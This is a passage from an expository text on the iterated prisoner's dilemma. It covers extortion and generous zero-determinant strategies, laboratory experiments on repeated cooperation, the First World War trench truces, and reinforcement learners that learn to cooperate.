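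Competition between groups did little better on its own. It supported cooperation only if few people migrated, the richer group nearly always won, and people migrated before they played, so that the gains from cooperation stayed in the group that produced them. But repetition and group competition together often produced far more cooperation than the sum of their separate effects. Repetition gave groups of escalators higher payoffs, and competition removed groups in which escalation had started to decay. The combination worked even though differences between groups made up only about 4 to 7 per cent of the total variation in strategies.

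Because nobody knows how ancestral groups lived, the study covered 936 combinations of assumptions, with 50 simulated populations for each. Efferson and his co-authors also reran the simulations with players who made mistakes. The results were almost the same as long as ambiguous strategies were allowed. Without those strategies, mistakes slowed the spread of cooperation so much that repetition failed to support it even in the version where it had previously succeeded. The researchers conclude that "repeated interactions merit just as much infamy as group selection", which many biologists distrust.

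That verdict may be too sweeping, because the players in this model respond only to their partner's latest gift. In 2002 Killingback and Doebeli found that graded cooperation could evolve gradually and last if players based their contributions on their own recent payoffs, which depend on what both players did. However, Efferson and his colleagues point out that giving players longer memories has also undermined cooperation in the ordinary two-move game. They add that clear cases of reciprocal altruism among animals are surprisingly rare, which is a problem for any theory in which repetition alone is enough for cooperation.

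They also had members of two horticultural groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play a single round of the game. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage. Second movers said in advance how much they would return for each possible gift. First movers gave generously to partners from their own group, and second movers tended to escalate. When partners came from the other group, first movers gave less and second movers de-escalated, although nobody remembered any hostility between the groups.

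Only the model that combined repetition with group competition reliably predicted this pattern. The support is modest, because the experiment involved only two groups, and local customs about how to treat strangers might produce the same behaviour without that evolutionary history. If the explanation is right, the process that made human reciprocity last also made it weaker towards outsiders. In the simulations, players who evolved to be generous to their own group also evolved to let cooperation with outsiders decline.

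## Extortion strategies: when a selfish player gains from repetition

In the simulations of evolution, exploiters depended on partners who could not or would not retaliate. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described strategies that also exploit partners who are free to retaliate and want the highest possible score. They showed that such a partner does best by cooperating in every round, while the exploiter takes most of the gain. Of all the results about repeated games, this one gives the strongest support to the claim that selfishness pays in a lasting relationship.

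### Four probabilities

A *memory-one strategy* depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. In the table, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the partner's.

| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
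| Unconditional defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

Press and Dyson assume a very long game, in which the opening move usually makes no difference. They also prove that a longer memory doesn't help anyone facing a memory-one player. Whatever strategy the partner uses, switching to some memory-one strategy would leave both players' scores unchanged.

For certain choices of the four probabilities, the two players' average scores must lie on a particular straight line, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson call these *zero-determinant strategies*, after a step in their proof in which a determinant (a number calculated from a square array of other numbers) equals zero. *Extortion strategies* are the ones that enforce

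own score − P = χ × (partner's score − P),

where χ (chi) is greater than 1. A score minus P is a player's *surplus*, the amount by which it exceeds the payoff from mutual defection. An extortioner with χ = 3 always gets three times the partner's surplus.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a simpler proof without determinants. The next table applies it to the extortioner above. The third column gives the expected change from the extortioner's last move to its next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

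| Extortioner, partner | Chance of cooperating next | Expected change | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Over a long game, a player switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation, give or take one. The changes in the third column therefore average zero over all the rounds. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so that column also averages zero. This means the extortioner's surplus is three times the partner's. The partner can affect how often each outcome occurs, but not the numbers in the table.

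### What the partner can do about it

If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon does the same, and both get 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner then averages 21/11 points a round, or about 1.91, and no other strategy would earn the partner more. The extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73, which is more than the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation.

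Extortion can work even if the partner doesn't understand it. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with χ = 5 playing against a partner who made small changes of strategy and kept those that raised their own score. In all ten simulations they plot, and in many others, the partner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points a round while the extortioner scored 3.94. They did not prove that such a partner always ends up cooperating fully.

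As χ increases, the extortioner's best score approaches 4⅓ and the partner's approaches 1. These are the same limits as in the unequal equilibria of the folk theorem, but those equilibria require both players to expect the arrangement and the threat that backs it. Extortion requires only that one player follow a fixed rule and the other respond to incentives. It also isn't an equilibrium when the partner always cooperates, because the extortioner could then get 5 points a round by always defecting. Doing so, however, would remove the partner's reason to cooperate.

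Tit-for-tat is the limiting case with χ = 1, in which both players get the same surplus. Other zero-determinant strategies let a player set their partner's score to any value between 1 and 3, though no player can set their own. Press discovered these score-setting strategies when a computer search kept crashing. The program relied on each player's strategy affecting that player's own score, which doesn't happen when the opponent has fixed that score.

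Press and Dyson advise an extortioner whose partner merely adapts to "go to lunch" and leave the strategy running. A partner who realises that the extortioner can also change strategy can instead defect until the terms improve. The game then resembles the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But defecting won't improve the terms if the extortioner has left the strategy running and isn't there to change it.

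The advantage therefore goes to the player who won't adapt, and either player can take that role. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies to counter extortion. Suppose the partner sticks to a rule under which their average score falls short of 3 points by 1.5 times as much as the extortioner's does. An extortioner with χ = 3 then averages 1.86 points, while one with χ = 2 averages 2 and one with χ = 1.2 averages 2.5. The extortioner's score approaches 3 as χ approaches 1, so an extortioner who wants more points has to become fairer.

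### What people made of the result

Some commentators thought the result reversed Axelrod's. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), a discussion on the website Edge, the writer William Poundstone concluded that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". That July, the mathematician Mike Shulman called the paper groundbreaking in a blog post, but he was already complaining about hype and misinterpretation (Shulman, 2012, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

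Press said it would be a shame if the paper became another argument that greed is good. Two players who understood these strategies could make an enforceable treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it for a while if the other cheats. Neither could gain by cheating, because neither controls their own score.

In a tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, an extortion strategy won many matches but scored few points, while a generous strategy won few matches but scored many points. Dyson thought that winning matches is what counts in evolution, and drew the darker conclusion that "cooperation loses and defection wins". Nowak and Sigmund objected in the same discussion that Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent is an individual who adapts, whereas evolution happens in populations, where a successful strategy increasingly meets copies of itself.

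### Extortioners among their own kind

When two extortioners with χ = 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, so both surpluses must be zero and each player gets only P, or 1 point a round. The next table gives average scores in a very long game without mistakes.

| Partner | Extortioner gets | Partner gets | Partner gets with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
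| Pavlov | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner never scores less than its partner. But once extortioners are common, they score 1 point a round against one another, and a Pavlov player or even an unconditional cooperator scores more against them. Adami and Hintze (2012) prove in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that no extortion strategy with a finite χ is evolutionarily stable. They also simulated populations of 1,024 in which Pavlov competed with a strategy that fixes its partner's score at 2. That strategy beat Pavlov in every match, by about 2.45 to 2, but Pavlov drove it out because Pavlov players scored 3 against one another.

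Exploiters could avoid this problem by recognising one another and cooperating. Adami and Hintze calculate that score-fixers who do this would displace unconditional defectors if they started with more than 20 per cent of the population. If the defectors learned to recognise and cooperate with one another too, the score-fixers would need more than 69 per cent. Other players could imitate the recognition signal, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

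Population size matters because an extortioner gains partly by lowering other players' scores. Suppose there is one extortioner, the rest are Pavlov players, and everyone plays everyone else. In a population of three, the extortioner averages 2.36 and each Pavlov player 2.23, because half of each Pavlov player's games are against the extortioner. In a population of four, the Pavlov players average 2.48 and are ahead. Dyson's view that winning matches is what counts is therefore roughly right only for very small populations.

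In simulations with all memory-one strategies, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, it sometimes helped cooperation get started. Extortioners score the same as unconditional defectors in a population of defectors, so they can become common by chance. Pavlov players, who do badly among defectors, can then spread by displacing extortioners. Extortion can also help cooperation get started among learning programs.

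Extortion can also last when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them. When both adapted at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, the hosts evolved to extort them and ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Biologists call this advantage of adapting slowly the *Red King effect*, and it resembles the advantage an extortioner gets from keeping a fixed strategy while the opponent adapts.

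### Generous strategies, partners and rivals

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the mirror image of extortion. *Generous* zero-determinant strategies enforce

R − own score = χ × (R − partner's score).

If both players cooperate throughout, each gets R. If the partner defects, both get less than R, and the generous player gets the least. A generous player therefore never outscores its partner, but the partner still does best by cooperating, and two generous players who play each other both get R.

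In simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion, evolution within the zero-determinant strategies led to generosity. However, a strategy that is too generous can be replaced by mutants. When differences in score have only a weak effect on who gets copied, selection cannot favour any mutant over a generous strategy in a population of *N* if χ is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). The limit is about 1.7 in a population of ten and approaches 2 in a very large one. A generous player can therefore lose more than a defecting partner and still resist replacement, provided it loses less than twice as much.

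Stewart and Plotkin also let populations evolve through all memory-one strategies. Except when very small, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near these safe generous strategies as expected by chance. Because the strategies are a tiny part of the whole range, the populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere. The strategies' safety also doesn't end the cycles in which naive cooperators spread by chance and defectors follow.

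Later work by Hilbe, Nowak and others sorts strategies into *partners* and *rivals*. A partner strategy aims at mutual cooperation and ensures that the other player can't do better than that. A rival strategy aims never to score less than the other player. Generous strategies are partners, while extortion and unconditional defection are rivals. As one of the researchers explains in *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), someone using a partner strategy has to accept that the other person will sometimes get more. Someone who exploits a partner to some extent would still have earned more by cooperating fully.

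Nowak told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that a very small subset of strategies are partners or rivals, but that "evolution always leads to one or the other". Large populations and stable relationships favour partners, while small populations and short games favour rivals. Rivals end up defecting against each other.

The two categories overlap slightly. Without mistakes, tit-for-tat belongs to both, since it cooperates with its own kind and never falls behind over a long game. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds and make no random choices. A tiny fraction were "friendly rivals", which belong to both categories, and one of these, called CAPRI, prevailed in simulated evolution under a wide range of conditions. The trade-off between getting along and refusing to be beaten is therefore partly due to short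 memory.

### People facing extortionate programs

People may not give in to extortion even when doing so would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents, ten times the standard values.

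| Program | Its average if the student always cooperated | Its actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | 37.3 cents | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | 33.1 cents | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity (χ = 1.5) | 30 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity (χ = 3) | 30 cents | 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored the students they played, as the theory requires, but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten, while cooperation with the extortionate ones rose only from 30.3 to 39.7 per cent, which could have been chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all,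 compared with one in thirty of those facing generous ones.

A student who cooperated with the strong extortioner in ten percentage points fewer rounds lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner 2.9 cents. The researchers interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating earned them more, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

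Press and Dyson's partner accepts 1.91 points because the alternative is 1. Someone who would rather have 1 point than an unfair 1.91 is much harder to exploit, so extortion works best on purely self-interested people. The programs in this experiment could not improve their terms when students refused, but a human extortioner might have offered a better deal.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the strong extortion and strong generosity conditions with 256 students in China. They varied whether the game lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. Extortion outscored generosity only when the game was long and the students knew, averaging 2.94 points a round against 2.26. Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds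 to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

When students in the long game didn't know they were playing a machine, they cooperated less with the extortioner over time, and generosity scored more than extortion. More time to learn was therefore not enough to make them give in. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person.

Even where extortion did best, its average score over the whole game was slightly below the 3 points earned by mutual cooperation. In the last 60 rounds its average reached 3.13, about 4 per cent more than steady cooperation, after hundreds of rounds of training the partner. The comparison also somewhat favoured extortion, because the generous program had a χ of 3, well above Stewart and Plotkin's limit of 2. A less generous program might have lost less to students who kept defecting.

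### When extortion pays

Extortion benefits a player with few partners, if those partners adapt instead of refusing and have no better option. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* shows how unequal power can create these conditions between people. In one version of the experiment, one member of each group had the power to replace another. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. They cooperated in 37.1 per cent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59.2 per cent. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, the others with the same power averaged 22.1, and the extortioners' partners averaged 16.1.

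People also try to extort when they have no such power, but usually with less success. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that subjects succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, trying to extort only made cooperation break down.

Outside rewards can sustain extortion even when it earns fewer points than generosity. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players beat their partners but earned less than generous players, until the experimenters offered a €10 bonus for finishing ahead. Voters can supply a similar reward. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* found that people elected representatives who got other groups to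 contribute while contributing less themselves. These representatives served their own group, so their behaviour was not simply selfish, but it left other groups to contribute more.

Wang and colleagues point out that an institution with a rigid policy may be in much the same position as a computer program, and give the example of a firm that rewards its workers just often enough to keep them working hard. They think people facing such a strategy cannot avoid extortion unless they have an outside option.

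The more a partner's outside option is worth, the less an extortioner can gain. A partner who could get 2 points a round elsewhere would leave an extortioner whose χ was above 8/3, so the extortioner could score at most 3.67. An alternative worth 2.5 would limit χ to about 1.56 and the extortioner's score to 3.33. If the partner could easily find someone else who would cooperate fully, the alternative would be worth 3, and the extortioner could keep the partner only by lowering χ to 1.

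## How people play: laboratory experiments and the trench truces of the First World War

The folk theorem allows patient players to cooperate steadily or defect permanently, and only evidence can show which they do. Testing this requires a game whose last round nobody can foresee, but every laboratory session must end. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan solved this problem with a random stopping rule, under which the game continues after each round with a fixed probability that all the players know. That probability is δ, so the experimenter can control how much the future matters.

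The early results were disappointing. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. But the subjects played a programmed opponent, had little chance to learn, and competed for a prize that went to the best player, which changed the payoffs of the game.

The economist Pedro Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), avoided these problems. He had 390 students in Los Angeles play one another for money, with a new partner for each game. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game continued. The students were still learning in the first three games at each δ. In later games, they cooperated in about 9 per cent of moves when δ was 0, 27 per cent when it was 1/2 and 37 per cent when it was 3/4.

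Games with a higher δ also last longer, which might encourage cooperation. To test this, Dal Bó ran other sessions in which players knew the length of each game, which equalled the average length of the random ones. In the first round, 46 per cent cooperated if the game would last four rounds on average, compared with 35 per cent if it would last exactly four. In the four-round games, cooperation fell to 11 per cent by the last round, about the same as in a game played only once.

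He also compared two sets of payoffs with δ at 1/2. In both, the temptation was 100 points and the sucker's payoff was 10. Mutual cooperation earned each player 65 points in the first set and 75 in the second, while mutual defection earned 35 and 45. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54 in the first set and 0.45 in the second, so only the second set allowed it. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. The difference was in the direction the theory predicted, but most pairs who could have sustained cooperation didn't.

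### How risky it is to cooperate first

One reason is that players don't know what their partners will do. Suppose each player uses either grim trigger or permanent defection. With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.75, grim trigger earns 12 points against a grim trigger partner, while permanent defection earns 8. Against a permanent defector, grim trigger earns 1 point less than permanent defection. If *p* is the chance that the partner is using grim trigger, then grim trigger is the better choice when 4*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/5.

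With δ at 0.55, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it now has an advantage of less than half a point over defecting against a grim trigger partner. The player must be at least 69 per cent sure of the partner for cooperation to be worth the risk. In general, the confidence required is

(P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R)].

Economists call this the size of the *basin of attraction* of permanent defection, because it is the range of beliefs for which defecting is better. If it is below one half, cooperation is *risk dominant*, meaning that a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy should cooperate. With the standard payoffs, cooperation is risk dominant when δ is above 0.6, but it can be an equilibrium when δ is as low as 0.5. Unlike the equilibrium threshold, the size of the basin depends on the sucker's payoff, which is what a player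 risks getting by cooperating first.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how much this matters. They had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, changing partners at random. The temptation payoff was 50 points, the payoff for mutual defection 25 and the sucker's payoff 12. The reward for mutual cooperation and the value of δ varied between sessions.

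| δ | Reward | Confidence required | Cooperated in round 1 of the first game | Cooperated in round 1, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first game, cooperation differed little between conditions and in no clear order, but the differences grew with experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, cooperation in a game's opening round fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 per cent in games that began after about 110 rounds. It also fell, from 31 to 22 per cent, where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. It rose from 47 to 71 per cent where cooperation was risk dominant.

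Cooperation therefore became common only when the payoffs and δ were well inside the range that makes it an equilibrium. Even among the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, three ended with less cooperation than they started with, and six with more.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same pattern in a much larger body of data, pooled from 15 studies with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. By the seventh game, subjects cooperated in the first round an average of 14 per cent of the time where cooperation was not an equilibrium and 49 per cent where it was. The average was 16 per cent where cooperation was not risk dominant and 56 per cent where it was.

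Two of the pooled games show how much the sucker's payoff matters. Both had δ at 0.875, and cooperation was easily an equilibrium in both. If the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1, the temptation was about 3.7 in one game and 4 in the other, but the sucker's payoff was 0.3 in the first and −6 in the second. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player needed to be 5 per cent confident that the other would cooperate too in the first game, and 35 per cent confident in the second. By their seventh repeated game, about 86 per cent of players facing the sucker's payoff of 0.3 opened with cooperation, compared with only about a third of those facing −6.

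### Learning what to expect

People's confidence in new partners depends partly on how earlier ones behaved. In the pooled data, players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their previous partner had done so in the last game, even though the new partner was usually someone else. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although the length was random and gave no information about the next game. When people start with about as much confidence as cooperation requires, a few early games could therefore make one group more cooperative and a similar group less so.

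Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, but players differed substantially in the strategies they thought their partners were using. This supports the idea that people cooperate or defect partly because of what they expect their partners to do.

Some people fail to sustain cooperation even when they know how their partner will play. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play robots that they knew would use grim trigger. Cooperation in the first round rose with δ and was higher than the theory predicted. But some players cooperated and then defected, perhaps because they guessed that the game was about to end. Others defected and then tried cooperating, which is pointless because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection.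 People who did better on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often.

### The strategies people use and their reasons

Researchers can rarely identify a strategy from a record of moves, because two players who always cooperate could be using grim trigger, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. They therefore estimate which mixture of strategies best explains a whole set of games, allowing for occasional mistakes. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most play in 15 of 17 experimental conditions, including some in which subjects were asked to specify their strategies in advance.

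Pavlov, which did well in simulated evolution, was never common. Its rule of cooperating after both players have defected may seem odd to people. The popularity of tit-for-tat also shows that people don't limit themselves to threats that would be rational to carry out.

Most of this cooperation seems to be strategic. The survey describes a study by Dreber and colleagues that compared how people played repeated games with how they played a *dictator game*, in which one person decides how much money to give to another. People who gave more also cooperated more in repeated games, but only when cooperation was not an equilibrium. Most participants said their motive was to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

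Reuben and Suetens separated the motives more directly by letting players choose one move in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. People defected more often if it was the last, and few then returned a partner's cooperation, so neither kindness nor gratitude explains much of their cooperation in earlier rounds.

This may also help explain the mixed evidence about economics students. In his 2005 experiment, Dal Bó found that they cooperated less than other students when cooperation was not an equilibrium, but about as much when it was. Two later studies found no reliable difference. Frank and his co-authors found their gap in single games, so it may be weak evidence of how economists behave in lasting relationships.

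### When moves go wrong

In most of these experiments, every defection was deliberate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), added noise by having the computer reverse one move in eight. Players knew the error rate and saw when their own move had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. δ was 7/8.

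When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, permanent defection was the only equilibrium. People still cooperated 32 per cent of the time, but permanent defectors earned the most. With the larger benefits, people cooperated between 49 and 61 per cent of the time, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

The players adapted to the noise by being slower to retaliate. In the sessions with larger benefits, they cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without noise. Several wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. After cooperation broke down, they tried it again in 18 to 33 per cent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 per cent without noise.

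Fudenberg and colleagues call the first trait leniency and the second forgiveness. The successful strategies were all lenient, and many were also forgiving. The most common included tit-for-two-tats and versions of grim trigger that wait for two or three defections in a row. Relatively few people used ordinary tit-for-tat. In Axelrod's second tournament, programs that tested for weakness had taken advantage of tit-for-two-tats. Some players in the experiment also tried to exploit lenient partners, but leniency prevented accidents from setting off needless retaliation.

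The damage depended on how common the errors were. When the benefit of cooperating was largest, cooperation averaged 78 per cent without noise, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Some people defected permanently in every condition, although this strategy did badly when most others were willing to cooperate. A 2016 replication supported the original finding, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications.

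Risk dominance predicted cooperation less well in these games. Tit-for-tat was risk dominant over permanent defection only if cooperating gave the partner 5 or 8 points. But the largest increase in cooperation came when that benefit rose from 3 to 4 points, which first made cooperation an equilibrium. Risk dominance compares only two strategies, and people who can be lenient have more options.

### When everyone knows the last round

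Earlier experiments had found plenty of cooperation in games of known length, although backward induction predicts defection in every round. Their results conflicted on whether experience made people defect earlier or later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier studies and then ran their own, in which students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. They used two sets of payoffs, one of which made cooperation harder.

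The confidence required to cooperate first can also be calculated for games of known length, again by comparing grim trigger with permanent defection.

| Game | Confidence required | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Harder payoffs, four rounds | 85% | Fell with experience |
| Easier payoffs, four rounds | 42% | Mostly stayed between 40% and 60% |
| Harder payoffs, eight rounds | 39% | Mostly stayed between 40% and 60% |
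| Easier payoffs, eight rounds | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

In the two middle games, people cooperated no more over eight rounds than over four. Backward induction takes more steps in the longer game, so they should have cooperated more in it if they were cooperating because they could not follow the reasoning. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because players have more to gain from cooperating. This counts against explanations like Nash's, which rely on the difficulty of reasoning back from the end, although eight rounds are far fewer than the hundred he was discussing.

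With experience, players came to use what Embrey and colleagues call *threshold strategies*. A player using one cooperates up to a planned round, as long as the partner does too, and then defects for the rest of the game. At first, many players switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. As they stopped, stray defections in the opening rounds became rarer, so the first defection tended to come later.

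Once people had settled on threshold strategies, they began to defect earlier, because the best reply to a partner using such a strategy is to defect one round before the partner does. An experiment could appear to show people learning to cooperate or learning to defect, depending on whether the adoption of threshold strategies or the shift to earlier defection was faster.

Cooperation therefore does unravel as backward induction suggests, but very slowly. In the easier eight-round game, first-round cooperation had not begun to fall after thirty games. Simulations based on how individual students learned suggest that some cooperation could survive much longer in games like this one. Alchian and Williams played only one game at RAND, so they had no chance to apply what they learned from its ending to another game.

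### The trench truces

Axelrod's best-known example from outside the laboratory is the Western Front in the First World War. During quiet periods, some British and German units stopped trying to kill each other, an arrangement known as "live and let live". Axelrod drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs.

Axelrod treated the opposing units as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each could gain by weakening the enemy before the next battle, but both were better off if neither fired than if both did. The same units often faced each other for weeks, so either could retaliate if the other broke the truce. He concluded that the soldiers were practising the kind of reciprocity that tit-for-tat represents.

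Binmore objects that the two sides "didn't begin by being nice to each other", whereas tit-for-tat cooperates from the start. He agrees that understanding how hostile groups come to cooperate is vital, but sees no point in a model that assumes they already do. Two players who both start by defecting and then copy each other will keep defecting unless something interrupts them.

Axelrod did suggest some interruptions to the fighting. For example, the two sides often ate at the same times, and bad weather could make combat almost impossible. Soldiers could then extend a lull that neither side had planned. This partly answers Binmore by explaining how restraint might begin, but the explanation comes from the circumstances of the trenches, not from tit-for-tat.

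The soldiers' payoffs are also uncertain. If they would have fired whenever they could do so without reprisal, the truce depended on the threat of retaliation. If they preferred not to kill, or thought firing would only expose them to danger, they had little temptation to resist, and there was perhaps no prisoner's dilemma. The fact that a unit held its fire is not enough to establish what its soldiers wanted.

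The truces also went against the demands of the soldiers' own commanders. Units could hide them from headquarters by firing regularly but aiming to miss. According to Axelrod, commanders eventually destroyed the system by ordering raids on enemy trenches. Raids were hard to fake because they were expected to produce prisoners or casualties. They also provoked retaliation, and neither side could rely on the other's restraint any longer.

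A truce could save lives on both sides of one stretch of the front while breaking the soldiers' obligations to their own army. It might also put other soldiers at risk, if the enemy troops it spared went on to fight elsewhere.

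## Learning algorithms that teach themselves to cooperate or collude

People in the laboratory often needed many games to learn what worked against their partners. Computer programs can learn in a similar way over many thousands of games. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that brought good results. It learns only from these rewards, without being told which actions are right.

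A common learning algorithm, *Q-learning*, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

### Why simple learners tend to defect

Suppose two learners start by choosing at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time whatever happens, cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so both learners shift towards defection. Once both mostly defect, a learner that occasionally tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 when it does, which seems to confirm that defection is better. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this trap. With some settings its learners escaped fairly often, but they could fall back into another long period of defection.

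The underlying problem is that each learner treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the other is learning too. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) tested various Q-learners against tit-for-tat and against one another. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, whose rule never changes, but they had difficulty against another learner because its behaviour kept changing. Those that considered more past rounds and kept experimenting for longer did best.

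Simple learners can end up cooperating. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that pairs of Q-learners cooperate if they give enough weight to both past experience and future rewards. Dolgopolov proves in *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* that a wide class of such learners always settles into one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether they cooperate or defect.

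*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that a Q-learner playing a copy of itself can move from permanent defection to Pavlov if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. In the simplest case, experience lowers the learner's estimate for defecting until cooperating looks better, and it switches. Its copy has the same estimates and switches at the same moment, so neither gets the sucker's payoff. The two alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection for a while, then learn to keep cooperating.

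This is easier for the copies than for two programs that learned separately, because the copies share their estimates. The result also requires Pavlov to be an equilibrium, which it can be only when δ is above (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs that threshold is 1, so the result never applies to them. If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, any δ above 1/2 would be high enough.

### Shaping the other learner

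A learner that takes its partner's learning into account can try to influence it, an approach known as *opponent shaping*. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for doing this. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy in whatever direction would earn more if its partner's strategy stayed the same. A learner using the new method works out how its partner's strategy will change after one more step of learning, and how its own strategy affects that change. For instance, if it returns cooperation more reliably, its partner's next step will be towards cooperating more, so reciprocity becomes worth learning.

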